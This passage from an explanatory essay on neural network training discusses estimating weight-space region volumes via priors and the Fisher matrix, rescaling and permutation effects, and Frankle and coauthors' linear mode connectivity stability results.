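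Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and keeps its behaviour only if 100 of them each stay within an interval that holds 1 percent of the prior probability. The other 900 can take any value. A random draw from the prior meets all 100 constraints with probability 0.01^100, so it would take about 10^200 draws to find one that does. The 900 free weights don't affect this number, but any change in them counts towards Euclidean distance.

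The Fisher matrix F gives a rough estimate of the region's shape. If we allow a KL divergence of up to ε, the approximation KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ lets the weights move

√(2ε / λᵢ)

along the i-th eigenvector of F, where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying these lengths gives the volume, up to a constant. Directions with no effect on the predictions have λᵢ = 0, so the estimate is infinite unless the prior limits how far the weights can go. We also have to choose ε, and a looser tolerance makes the region larger and the search look less selective.

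Rescaling can distort this estimate if it covers only the immediate surroundings of one setting of the weights. Take a ReLU neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the function unchanged, but it stretches the surrounding region by a factor of 2^10 and shrinks it by a factor of 2, so the region's plain volume grows by a factor of 512. A calculation that covered the whole connected region would avoid this distortion, because that region contains both settings.

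Local volume also leaves out distant copies of the same function, such as the 512! orderings of a layer of 512 neurons. If these lie in separate regions of equal size, the function is 512! times as probable as we would estimate from one region, so local volume overstates its rarity by about 3,875 bits. The error is the same for two networks of the same shape, so it cancels when we compare their rarity.

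### When the outcome becomes fixed

All of these counts treat training as a single choice. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Jonathan Frankle and his coauthors studied how the range of possible outcomes shrinks during a run. Like Fort and colleagues in their kernel study, they copied a network after k steps and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They called the network stable from step k if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between the final networks.

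Only the small MNIST network was stable from initialization. For the larger networks, error halfway between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But all of them became stable fairly early in training, as measured on test images.

| Network | Dataset | When it became stable | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
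| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this result. So the team repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run with the learning rate reset to its starting value. The instability hardly changed. On ImageNet, the result depended more on which data the team used to measure instability. When they used training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable in the range they tested.

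Most of a run's path length can come after the network has settled on one connected region. ResNet-20 trained for 63,000 steps and had settled by step 2,000. Its learning rate fell by a factor of ten at step 32,000 and again at step 48,000. If the gradients had stayed the same size throughout, about 94 percent of the path length would have come after step 2,000.

The test needs no prior because it starts from the weights training has reached. Rescaling a neuron by the same factor in both copies doesn't affect the result, because every network on the line between them still computes the same function. Rescaling only one copy can create a barrier, but two copies of the same network are unlikely to end up at very different scales.

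The barrier test doesn't count candidates, though. A barrier shows that the order of the data could still send training to at least two separate regions, but not whether there are two or millions. If there is no barrier, the copies ended in the same region, but that region can contain many functions. The test also keeps the first k steps fixed, so it can't detect how many outcomes other initializations would have allowed.
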